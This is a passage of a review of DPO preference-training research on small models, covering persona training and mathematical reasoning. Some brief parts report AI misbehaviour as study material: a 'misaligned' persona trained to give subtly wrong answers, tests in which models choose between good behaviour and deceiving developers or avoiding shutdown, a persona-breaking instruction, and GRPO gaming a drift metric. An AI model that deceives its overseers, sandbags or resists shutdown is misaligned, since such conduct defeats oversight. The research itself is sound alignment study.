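| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone kept the models in character more often than not, and the SFT stage removed more than half of the remaining lapses. It is less clear why SFT helped, because Maiya and colleagues did not compare the reflections with an equal amount of extra DPO. The SFT stage also included long conversations, while the DPO pairs were answers to prompts, so practice with several turns may explain part of the improvement.

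Another test added instructions meant to break the persona, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond according to its "real identity". Models that had the persona only in their system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes, held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning did best on average, and again both stages together beat DPO alone. The test puts prompting at a disadvantage because the added instruction directly contradicts the system prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model doesn't rely on an instruction to keep the persona. The result matters less for developers whose users don't want to break the persona.

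An LLM judge also compared answers for coherence. The models with both stages of training beat prompted ones in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but in only 57% on Gemma, where the standard error was 6 points. For Gemma, a good system prompt may therefore produce answers nearly as coherent as training does. Steered answers were sometimes incoherent. In one, Llama steered towards sarcasm wrote about vaccines in capital letters and then ran dozens of words together with hyphens. The models with both stages also beat those with DPO alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons, so DPO alone does not match the paper's headline results.

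### Revealed preferences

Asking a model to describe its own personality is a poor test, since earlier studies found that such descriptions only weakly match people's impressions. Maiya and colleagues instead gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and a judge inferred which trait it had picked. They repeated this 25,000 times with pairs drawn from about 150 traits and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

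After training, the gaps between the models' favourite and least favourite traits widened. The loving and flourishing personas moved away from traits such as arrogance, but flourishing became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while loving became gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful. Although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour, the models also learned to avoid the opposite behaviour.

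The three models also became more alike. The average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Qwen had been more methodical and formal than the others, and Gemma more excitable and even anxious, but training removed much of this difference. These results cover both stages, so they can't show how much of the change came from DPO alone. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so the models may have converged partly on the way GLM writes loving answers, which GLM would then recognise easily. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges.

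### The effect on general ability

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general ability, except for the misaligned persona. They tested three of the 11 personas on five benchmarks, again after both training stages. The scores here are percentages on four of those benchmarks: TruthfulQA, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (school and university knowledge).

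| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
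| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

The conclusion holds for Gemma and roughly for Llama, but not for Qwen. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with both benevolent personas, and the standard error of each score is only 1.2. Training Qwen to be more loving apparently made it more likely to endorse common misconceptions, or at least changed how it ranks the test's answers. Its WinoGrande score rose by 8 to 11 points with all three personas, including the saboteur. None of the personas is likely to have taught Qwen to resolve pronouns, so its original score was probably low for some reason unrelated to ability.

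The misaligned persona lowered Llama's scores by 13.5 points on MMLU and 17.3 on ARC Challenge. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this is by design, because the constitution calls for subtly wrong answers. But Qwen, with the same constitution, lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. It lost 19 on TruthfulQA, so it had adopted the persona, but the persona did not affect its answers to every kind of question.

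All five benchmarks score the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, with no chain of thought, so they can't show whether a poetic or impulsive assistant still adds 48 + 37 + 26 correctly when it has to write out the steps.

### Whether the rejected answer matters

*Open Character Training* does not compare DPO with the simpler method of plain SFT on the teacher's answers. In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on a different task. Their models had to reply in a conversation as a person with a given profile, which might include "I have a dog named pedro" and "I work in the healthcare industry". They first used SFT to train the models to choose the relevant fact and to reply. They then used DPO, with a reply written by a person as the chosen answer and a reply the model wrote without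 seeing the profile as the rejected one. Both replies suit the conversation, so much of the difference between them comes from the profile.

A separate classifier scored how consistent each reply was with the profile. For each fact in the profile, the reply scored 1 if it implied the fact, −1 if it contradicted the fact, and 0 otherwise.

| Second stage | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.641 |
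| More SFT, on the human replies | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| DPO, human replies against replies without the profile | 0.811 | 0.909 |

Training on the human replies alone made consistency worse, while pairing the same replies with rejected answers greatly improved it. This is the best evidence in any of the persona studies that the improvement comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. SFT may have reduced consistency because many human replies mention nothing from the profile, so it also teaches the model to leave the profile out.

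The size of the gain is less certain. Any reply that recites a fact scores well. In one example, the trained GPT-2 wrote that it loved Florida and then, "by the way", that it had a dog named Pedro. Li and colleagues also used the same score to decide when to stop training, which favours DPO in the final comparison. On Llama, two human raters saw a much smaller difference than the classifier did between the full method and a lighter form of supervised training. They rated the two 2.82 and 2.69 for consistency on a scale from 1 to 3, while the classifier scored them 0.909 and 0.642. Performance also declined when the DPO stage ran for too many steps.

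### Role-play that changes with the story

Some developers train small models specifically to play characters, as with one version of Index-1.9B (see the section on released models). A character in a novel is a harder target than a fixed persona, because the right behaviour depends on the point in the story. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with characters from 19 novels. It divides each character's development into phases and pairs situations, called probes, with the response that would suit each phase. Harry Potter, for instance, moves from wanting punishment in the first book to forgiveness in the fifth, so his response to a former bully who asks for help should differ between the two books.

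They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters by SFT and then DPO. In each of the 14,671 preference pairs, the chosen answer suits the character's current phase and the rejected one suits the phase just before or after. Both answers are in character, so the pairs train the model to match the current phase. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average score out of 100 from an LLM judge on five novels outside the training data.

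| Training | Prompt describes the character's development so far | Prompt gives only the name and chapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 37.2 |
| SFT | 52.3 | 41.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 56.9 | 43.0 |

DPO added 4.6 points when the prompt described the character's development and only 1.2 when it did not. DPO mainly taught the model to use the description. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that DPO can store an evolving character in the weights without a long prompt.

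Song and colleagues also found that DPO did better than SFT on 940 of 1,750 individual probes and worse on 702. The average gain was 1.9 points, which matches the result for the 32-billion-parameter model and not the small one. On the larger model, DPO raised scores in new situations but lowered them by about 4 points on scenes from the novels. Song and colleagues explain that neighbouring phases often call for the same behaviour in those scenes, so training the model to separate them does damage. This resembles the refusal experiment, but similar pairs can't be the whole explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs and improved by about 2 points on those scenes.

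The larger model's portrayal of Don Quixote illustrates the gain. After SFT, he kept his knightly voice in every phase, but after DPO he dropped it in his repentant phase and spoke of coming home to his family. Its portrayal of Hagrid got worse, because DPO had moved the model towards inward first-person narration, which suits brooding characters better than a loud and sociable one.

### Style, and a shortcut through the reasoning

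In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voice of eight fictional characters. The model plans the style in a short chain of thought before writing the sentence. To make rejected answers, Zhu removed the list of the character's typical words from the prompt and had the SFT model generate new answers, which were bland but had the right meaning. Zhu also discarded pairs whose two answers differed too much in length.

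With ordinary DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, and the margin kept growing. But the style score was still 0.610, as it had been after SFT, and the rewritten sentences had drifted further from the original meaning. Zhu's explanation is that the model could tell the two answers apart by their plans, so it didn't need to learn anything about the sentences. Zhu therefore copied the chosen answer's plan into the rejected one, so that the plan cancels out of the update and only the sentence is left to learn from. This raised the style score to 0.632.

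The gain is small, measured on 150 test sentences, and ordinary DPO still did better for one of the eight characters. It is probably more useful to know that anyone training a persona into a model that reasons before it answers should check whether the preference pairs differ in the reasoning. The implicit reward of the chosen answers also fell during training, which is another case of likelihood displacement when the chosen and rejected answers are similar.

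### Three hundred Stoic examples

Persona data can be scarce. In *StoicLLM*, Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026) tested how little is enough. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on 100 to 300 preference pairs using ORPO and AlphaPO, relatives of DPO that use no reference model. The chosen answers were passages from Seneca and Epictetus, with questions written to fit them, and the rejected answers came from the small models. Three LLM judges scored answers to 100 everyday questions on eight criteria, for a total between 8 and 40.

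| Condition | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be a Stoic philosopher | 27.79 | 17.65 |
| The same, after ORPO on 300 pairs | 28.98 | 25.13 |
| The same, after AlphaPO on 300 pairs | 30.92 | 21.56 |
| The same instruction with examples in the prompt, no training | 32.24 | 26.11 |

Training on three hundred preference pairs brought both models most of the way to the scores they reach with a few examples in the prompt, and it frees the prompt space those examples would take up. Few-shot prompting still scored highest. Every model was also instructed to be a Stoic during the test, so the experiment can't show whether training changed how the models behave by default.

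The models quickly picked up Stoic vocabulary and the theme of rational self-control. None averaged more than 2.2 out of 5 on duty towards other people, which is also central to Stoicism, and examples in the prompt hardly helped. Khan and colleagues attribute this to a gap in what small models learn in pretraining. However, they tested no large model, and their scoring gives the lowest mark when an idea is absent. A good answer about handling one's own frustration might not need to mention humanity at large, so the low scores could reflect the questions as much as the models.

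### Ignoring the user's persona

Assistants with a memory store facts about the user and add them to later prompts. These facts sometimes change the answer even when they have no bearing on the question. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that an irrelevant remark about the user's age, job or disability changed the values that models appealed to in their reasoning. For example, when asked about a workplace dispute, a model might focus on emotional support instead of legal risk because the user is young.

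To measure this, they labelled each step of the reasoning with one of 11 kinds of value, then compared the sequence of labels with and without the remark. Drift ranges from 0, when the sequences match, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In their DPO pairs, the preferred answer is helpful, acknowledges that the remark is irrelevant, and is not distracted by it. They also trained the same models with GRPO, using low drift as part of the reward. The table gives the drift for the better of two versions of each method, and the change in how often human raters found the answers free of distraction.

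| Model | Drift before | Drift after DPO | Drift after GRPO | Human rating, DPO | Human rating, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.204 | 0.224 | +3.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.215 | +6.9 points | −15.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.223 | 0.186 | +12.3 points | +13.3 points |

DPO reduced distraction on all three models, though most of the drift remained. Some of this drift is harmless, since two answers to an identical prompt also differ. DPO worked best with a mix of the new pairs and ordinary preference data. With this mix, every model's grade-school mathematics score rose, by 1.1 to 8.7 points, but Qwen's score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 52.9% to 46.8%.

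On Phi-4-mini, GRPO lowered the measured drift more than DPO did, but people found its answers far more distracted. GRPO had optimised the measure directly, and the measure no longer reflected what readers cared about. DPO's preference pairs may also have a drawback, since they reward the model for saying that a personal detail is irrelevant. A user with a disability may not want it mentioned in an answer about something else.

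### Dispositions from pretraining

Pretraining gives a model expectations about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT and DPO override these expectations. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in its content about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. In the test, each model had to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

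Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the good disposition did so 9% of the time. Both then went through identical SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. After this training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%. The good disposition therefore persisted, and the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action much more often. Overall, post-training made the model with the good disposition slightly worse.

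Bad dispositions were less predictable. A third model, trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, started at 51% but did better than the ordinary model after post-training. When such documents appeared only late in pretraining, the damage could persist through post-training.

Tice and colleagues report only the combined results of SFT and DPO, so we can't tell which was responsible. Their results are also weak evidence of what DPO could do with suitable data, because only 26,000 of the pairs concerned safety, and these mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or the pursuit of power. In *Open Character Training*, where every pair concerned the persona, three quite different models ended up with similar traits. DPO seems to leave a disposition mostly unchanged when the pairs don't concern it, so training a model to be polite may not make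 it trustworthy.

### How far judges can measure a persona

Zhu scored the same systems in three ways, which allows a rare comparison of the measures. An automatic score measures how closely a sentence's style matches the character's own lines, and drops to zero if the meaning has changed too much. An LLM judge rated how well the sentences fit the character, and five people familiar with role-play rated how natural they were.

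| System | Automatic style score | LLM judge (1–5) | People (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's SFT | 0.610 | 2.79 | not rated |
| Zhu's SFT, then DPO | 0.632 | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Plain SFT | 0.537 | 3.80 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.7, a much larger model, with a prompt | 0.194 | 4.92 | 3.02 |

The DPO model ranks first, second or third depending on the measure. GLM-4.7 packed its sentences with the character's catchwords, even when this changed the meaning. In one case, it turned a plain remark about training at the weekend into talk of alchemy and a sacred contract. The LLM judge gave such sentences nearly full marks for persona. People also found them the most natural, but marked them down heavily for changing the meaning. A developer who uses such a judge to select checkpoints could easily end up with a model that caricatures the character.

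Judges rank answers more consistently than they score them. The three judges in *StoicLLM* gave the same answers average totals of 20, 25 and 29 but largely agreed on their order. In *ARCANE*, three other LLM judges agreed with the main judge that the 32-billion-parameter DPO model was best, and human raters found 87% of the main judge's verdicts plausible. Judges can still disagree on subtler qualities. After Song and colleagues trained that model further with GRPO, the main judge scored it 5.7 points higher on following a character's development, while two others scored it 5 and 5.8 points lower.

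There is therefore good evidence that DPO can change a small model's manner, which almost any reader can see, and fairly good evidence that it changes which traits the model shows by default. The follow-up test in *Open Character Training* used a classifier to measure part of this second change after DPO alone. An LLM judge can confirm that an answer is kind, but not that the model acts on the values it expresses. None of these studies had people make blind comparisons of a model before and after its DPO stage. For someone training a single persona, a hundred such comparisons would take an afternoon and would probably be more useful than adding another judge.

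## Experiments on reasoning

When a program scores only the final answer, a model's score can improve without its reasoning improving. The model may have learned to put its answer in the place the program checks, or to settle on the answer it already gave most often. What researchers can conclude from an experiment depends largely on how they built the preference pairs.

### Three ways to build a pair

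The sum 48 + 37 + 26, which comes to 111, can supply all three kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect final answer | What is 48 + 37 + 26? | 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Write 1 and carry 2. 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. The sum is 111. | 48 + 37 = 85. 85 + 26 = 101. The sum is 101. |
| Split at the first wrong step | What is 48 + 37 + 26? 48 + 37 = 85. | 85 + 26 = 111. | 85 + 26 = 101. |
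| Stronger against weaker model | What is 48 + 37 + 26? | 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Write 1 and carry 2. 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12. The sum is 121. | 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Write 1. 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The sum is 91. |

A program can find the pair in the top row among the small model's own solutions. This takes little work, but the update lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the correct step 48 + 37 = 85.

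Splitting a solution at its first wrong step moves the correct reasoning before it into the prompt, so training changes only what comes after the prompt. The loss is still the ordinary DPO loss, in which a shared opening cancels anyway, so the extra precision comes entirely from the data. However, someone has to find the wrong step in each solution.

In the bottom row, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer, a smaller model wrote the rejected one, and nobody checks either answer. Both are wrong here, but the chosen answer includes the carry, so the pair is still useful for training. On another sum, only the smaller model might be right, and that pair would train the model to prefer the worse answer. The method relies on the larger model being better on average.

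### Correct against incorrect answers

Early evidence for pairing solutions by whether their final answers are correct came from a large model. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, built up to 10 pairs per problem, and trained on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They then repeated the process with new solutions from the trained model, for four rounds in total. Their loss adds a likelihood term to DPO's.

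They did the same for three rounds on ARC-Challenge and on the competition problems in MATH. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
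| DPO with the likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both mathematics tests. On GSM8K it made the chosen answers less likely, while the version with the likelihood term made them more likely, which fits the earlier account of likelihood displacement. A second round with fresh samples also helped more than doubling the number of pairs in a single round, giving 78.0% on GSM8K compared with 74.8%.

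Some of the 26-point gain on GSM8K may come from the model giving its most common answer more often. Taking the most common of 32 answers to each question raises the untrained model's accuracy from 55.6% to 70.7%. But voting also raises the trained model's accuracy, to 88.7%, which leaves a gap of 18 points, so training did more than make the most common answer more frequent. Better formatting probably explains little of the gain, because Meta had reported 56.8% for Llama 2 70B, close to the untrained model's score, with eight worked examples in the prompt to show the format.

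### Mistakes in one part of an answer

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argued that plain DPO does little for long solutions because most of a wrong solution is usually correct. They built about 10,000 pairs that split at the first wrong step:

1. Ask the model to solve a problem in numbered steps, and keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. Have a person or GPT-4 find the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected text.
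3. Give the model the correct steps before it and sample several continuations.
4. Keep the continuations that reach the right answer, and take the first step of one as the chosen text.

In one example from Lai and colleagues, the model must find the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step miscalculates −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides correctly and gets 3. A continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so Lai and colleagues also filtered out chosen steps that were wrong. They took the chosen steps from the model itself because corrections written by people or GPT-4 were much less probable under the model and harder for it to learn.

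| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath after SFT, 7B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2 after SFT, 7B | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 after SFT, 70B | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2 after SFT, 72B | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |

The method became known for a three-point gain by the largest model. The three 7-billion-parameter models gained between 1.0 and 1.5 points on MATH, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7. All three improved, so the effect is probably real, but it is small given that GPT-4 had to inspect thousands of solutions. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object to relying on GPT-4 and to ignoring every step except the first wrong one. They train a separate model to score all the steps.

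In *HiPO*, Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite answers from a mathematics question site as a restatement of the question, a line of reasoning and a final answer, then applied the DPO loss to one segment at a time. Training on the final answers alone lowered average accuracy by 6.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and about 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the restatement alone raised Qwen's average by 4.5 points, and training on the reasoning alone raised Llama's by 1.6. The poor result for final answers makes sense, because a contrast between "111" and "91" shows a model which number is right for one sum but not how to get it.

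Plain DPO on the original answers gave mixed results. For example, Qwen gained 1.6 points on GSM8K, but Llama lost 3.1 points on another test, Minerva. Comparing these results with those from the segmented data doesn't isolate the effect of the segments, because only the segmented data contained GPT-4.1's rewriting.

A model can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it picked a poor method. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, trained models to choose a method and to carry it out in separate phases. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 problems in eight ways, for instance by working backwards, and had an LLM judge score the results from 0 to 1. In the first phase they paired the best approach with each of the others. In the second they paired a better execution of one approach with a worse execution of the same approach.

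For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 64.2% to 66.1% after the first phase and to 69.8% after the second. Step-DPO alone reached 66.8%, and the two methods together reached 71.9%. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that choosing a strategy is the main bottleneck, but execution contributed 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, which suggests that execution is the larger bottleneck. With 150 test problems, the standard error is about 4 points, so the results don't firmly support either conclusion.

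### The delta learning hypothesis

Most of these methods try to find correct chosen answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a pair can improve a model even if its chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes. Imitating such an answer would either not help the model or make it worse. But if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some useful respect, the model can learn what to improve from the difference between them (the delta), and can end up writing better answers than the chosen one.

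They first tested this with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six.

| Training | Headings in the chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings the model used towards three. DPO trained it to use more, and no pair indicated a limit, so it turned nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis and also shows its danger, because a pair indicates which way the model should change but not by how much.

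They next tested general quality by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so that no chosen answer could be better than what it already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain means little alone, but the order of the results matches the hypothesis.

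The gains were much larger on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. In each preference pair, Geng and colleagues marked a small model's answer as better than that of the next smaller model in its family. With answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0. Olmo 3 later used delta learning too (see the section on released models).

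The claim that the pairs were weak is less clear for mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen scores 63.1% on MATH, about twice Tülu's 31.2%, so it gave Tülu strong answers to learn from on such problems, and GSM8K is a fairer test.

| Chosen model and its own score | Rejected model and its own score | Tülu before | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 66.2 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 39.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
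| Llama 3.2 3B, 75.7 | Llama 3.2 1B, 44.4 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 77.7 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 66.2 | 76.0 | 83.4 |

The top row is the most convincing because Tülu gained 3.8 points even though both models that wrote the preference pairs scored at least 9.8 points lower than it did. The scores measure only final answers, so they can't show how much of the gain came from better arithmetic.

### Why a pair can help when imitation does not

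Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a classifier that answers yes or no based on the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights define a direction, and when the inputs are evenly spread, accuracy depends only on the angle between this direction and the correct one.

Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. In the table below, the first number measures how far a classifier points in the correct direction, and the second measures how far it points towards a mistake that all the classifiers share.

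| Classifier | Correct direction | Shared mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Better teacher | 0.60 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Worse teacher | 0.28 | 0.96 | 59% |
| Student plus better teacher | 1.40 | 1.40 | 75% |
| Student plus better teacher minus worse teacher | 1.12 | 0.44 | 88% |

Adding only the better teacher, which corresponds to imitation, moves the student towards the mistake both teachers share. Also subtracting the worse teacher removes more of that mistake than the better teacher added, and the student ends up more accurate than either teacher. Adding 3.75 times the difference between the teachers would make the student perfect. Adding more than that overshoots, and accuracy falls back towards 85%. The theorem likewise guarantees improvement only for a suitable length of training.

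In this account, a pair can also do harm, because training would strengthen any mistake that the student shares with the better teacher but not with the worse one. The proof assumes many dimensions, which makes the teachers' errors unlikely to line up with the student's. Language models learn from much the same text and may well share errors, so the proof is more useful as an explanation of why the method works than as a guarantee that it will.

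Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the delta, the average gap in rating between the paired models' answers, grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made Tülu worse. In those runs, the probabilities of both answers in a pair fell. Since both were much better than Tülu's own, DPO was probably training Tülu out of good behaviour.

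### Which differences the model learns from

Two answers to a mathematics problem can differ in correctness, in the soundness of the plan or in how well each step follows from the last. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of these differences in Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It first confirmed that weak pairs also work for reasoning. Training Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to a 3-billion-parameter model's, with no check on correctness, worked about as well as training it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek R1. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's answers made Nemotron-8B worse.

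They then used 3,500 problems to build pairs of answers in every combination of correct and incorrect, all written by the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron. Training raised accuracy on mathematics from about 71.1% to 73.0% when correct answers were preferred to incorrect ones, and to 71.9% when both answers were incorrect. The other two combinations gave results in between, including the one that preferred incorrect answers to correct ones.

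Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the model learns concerns the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one also helped, even though the incorrect answer should usually have the worse reasoning. Part of the gain may come from something that any DPO run on these answers would change, such as length or format. Geng and colleagues found that reversed pairs lowered the average, so the two studies disagree on how much it matters which answer is preferred.

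To assess the reasoning, they had a large judge model rate answers for factuality, overall strategy, coherence between steps, accurate calculation and lack of padding. The rejected answer of 91 in the arithmetic example would lose marks for coherence because it drops the 2 that should carry over from 21. For each quality, they trained on the pairs whose two answers differed most in rating. Selecting by coherence was the most consistently effective. On hard mathematics, training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. A random 5,000 might have come close too, given how well random selection did in the online DPO study mentioned earlier.

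### Solving a problem and checking the answer

A model that solves more problems isn't necessarily better at noticing its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on pairs built from 2,000 GSM8K problems. In "forward" pairs, the preferred response was a correct solution and the rejected response was an incorrect one. In "backward" pairs, the model was given a problem with a proposed answer, and the preferred response was the correct verdict (pass or fail) on that answer. After training, each model solved test problems and then judged its own answers.

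| Model | Problems solved | Own wrong answers it failed | Own right answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Forward pairs | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Backward pairs | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Forward training raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which is 12 of the 350 test problems and could partly be due to chance. The share of its own mistakes that the model caught changed more, falling from 40 of 59 before training to 21 of 47 after. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, but the model had also become less likely to judge its own answers wrong.

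Backward training seems mainly to have made the model less willing to fail answers, rather than better at checking them. The share of all answers it failed dropped from 23% to 11%. Nikazad and Ramanujan describe the result as better calibration because the model rarely rejected a right answer, but it also caught fewer wrong ones. Its failing verdicts did become more reliable, with 68% justified compared with 51% before training. However, the backward model was tested on only 250 problems, so the 68% is based on 28 verdicts.

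### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A program that checks only whether the final answer is 111 would accept "48 + 37 = 84, and 84 + 26 = 111", where two mistakes cancel. Unsound reasoning is even more likely to reach the right answer when there are only a few possible answers. In the ARC experiment by Pang and colleagues, most questions had four options, so blind guesses would often have been correct and entered the data as chosen answers. Accuracy still rose, which shows that DPO tolerates some unsound chains of thought, though it doesn't show that DPO removes them.

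Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to answer such questions about contracts, statutes and privacy policies. A larger model examined the small model's errors and turned each into a general instruction for making the same kind of mistake. For arithmetic, an instruction might be "leave out the carried number". A teacher model followed each instruction on many questions to write the rejected answers, then corrected those answers to produce the chosen ones. Li and colleagues kept the pairs in which the small model was more confident in the flawed answer, and trained with SFT and then DPO.

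The experiments evaluated both the verdict and the reasoning. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, marked an answer as sound only if it found no error in the reasoning. The table gives the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher.

| Task | Correct verdict, before → after | Reasoning judged sound, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer QA | 79% → 96% | 70% → 89% |
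| Contracts QA | 87% → 93% | 81% → 83% |
| Sara Entailment (applying statutes) | 66% → 73% | 37% → 42% |
| Privacy Policy Entailment | 47% → 85% | 30% → 59% |

Both measures improved on every task, but the gap between them remained large on the harder ones. On Sara Entailment, at least 31% of the answers combined a correct verdict with reasoning that the judge faulted. The F1 score on that task, which falls if a model rarely gives one of the two possible verdicts, rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, so the model may have learned mostly which verdict is more common. The judge is also a small model, and its strictness may exaggerate the gap.

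Models trained with SFT and then DPO were consistently more accurate than models trained with SFT alone, so the rejected answers helped. The largest gains in the table, however, reflect the combined effect of a good teacher, targeted data and two kinds of training. Between 1,000 and 2,000 preference pairs were usually enough, so someone with one graphics card can use the method.

### Transfer to other tasks

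The training data for Nemotron-8B contained only mathematics, yet Lee and colleagues also saw gains in science questions and programming. They always took the rejected answers from the same 3-billion-parameter model, but took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models, up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at it. Scores on science and code rose steadily, so testing only mathematics would not have shown the benefit of using a more capable model.

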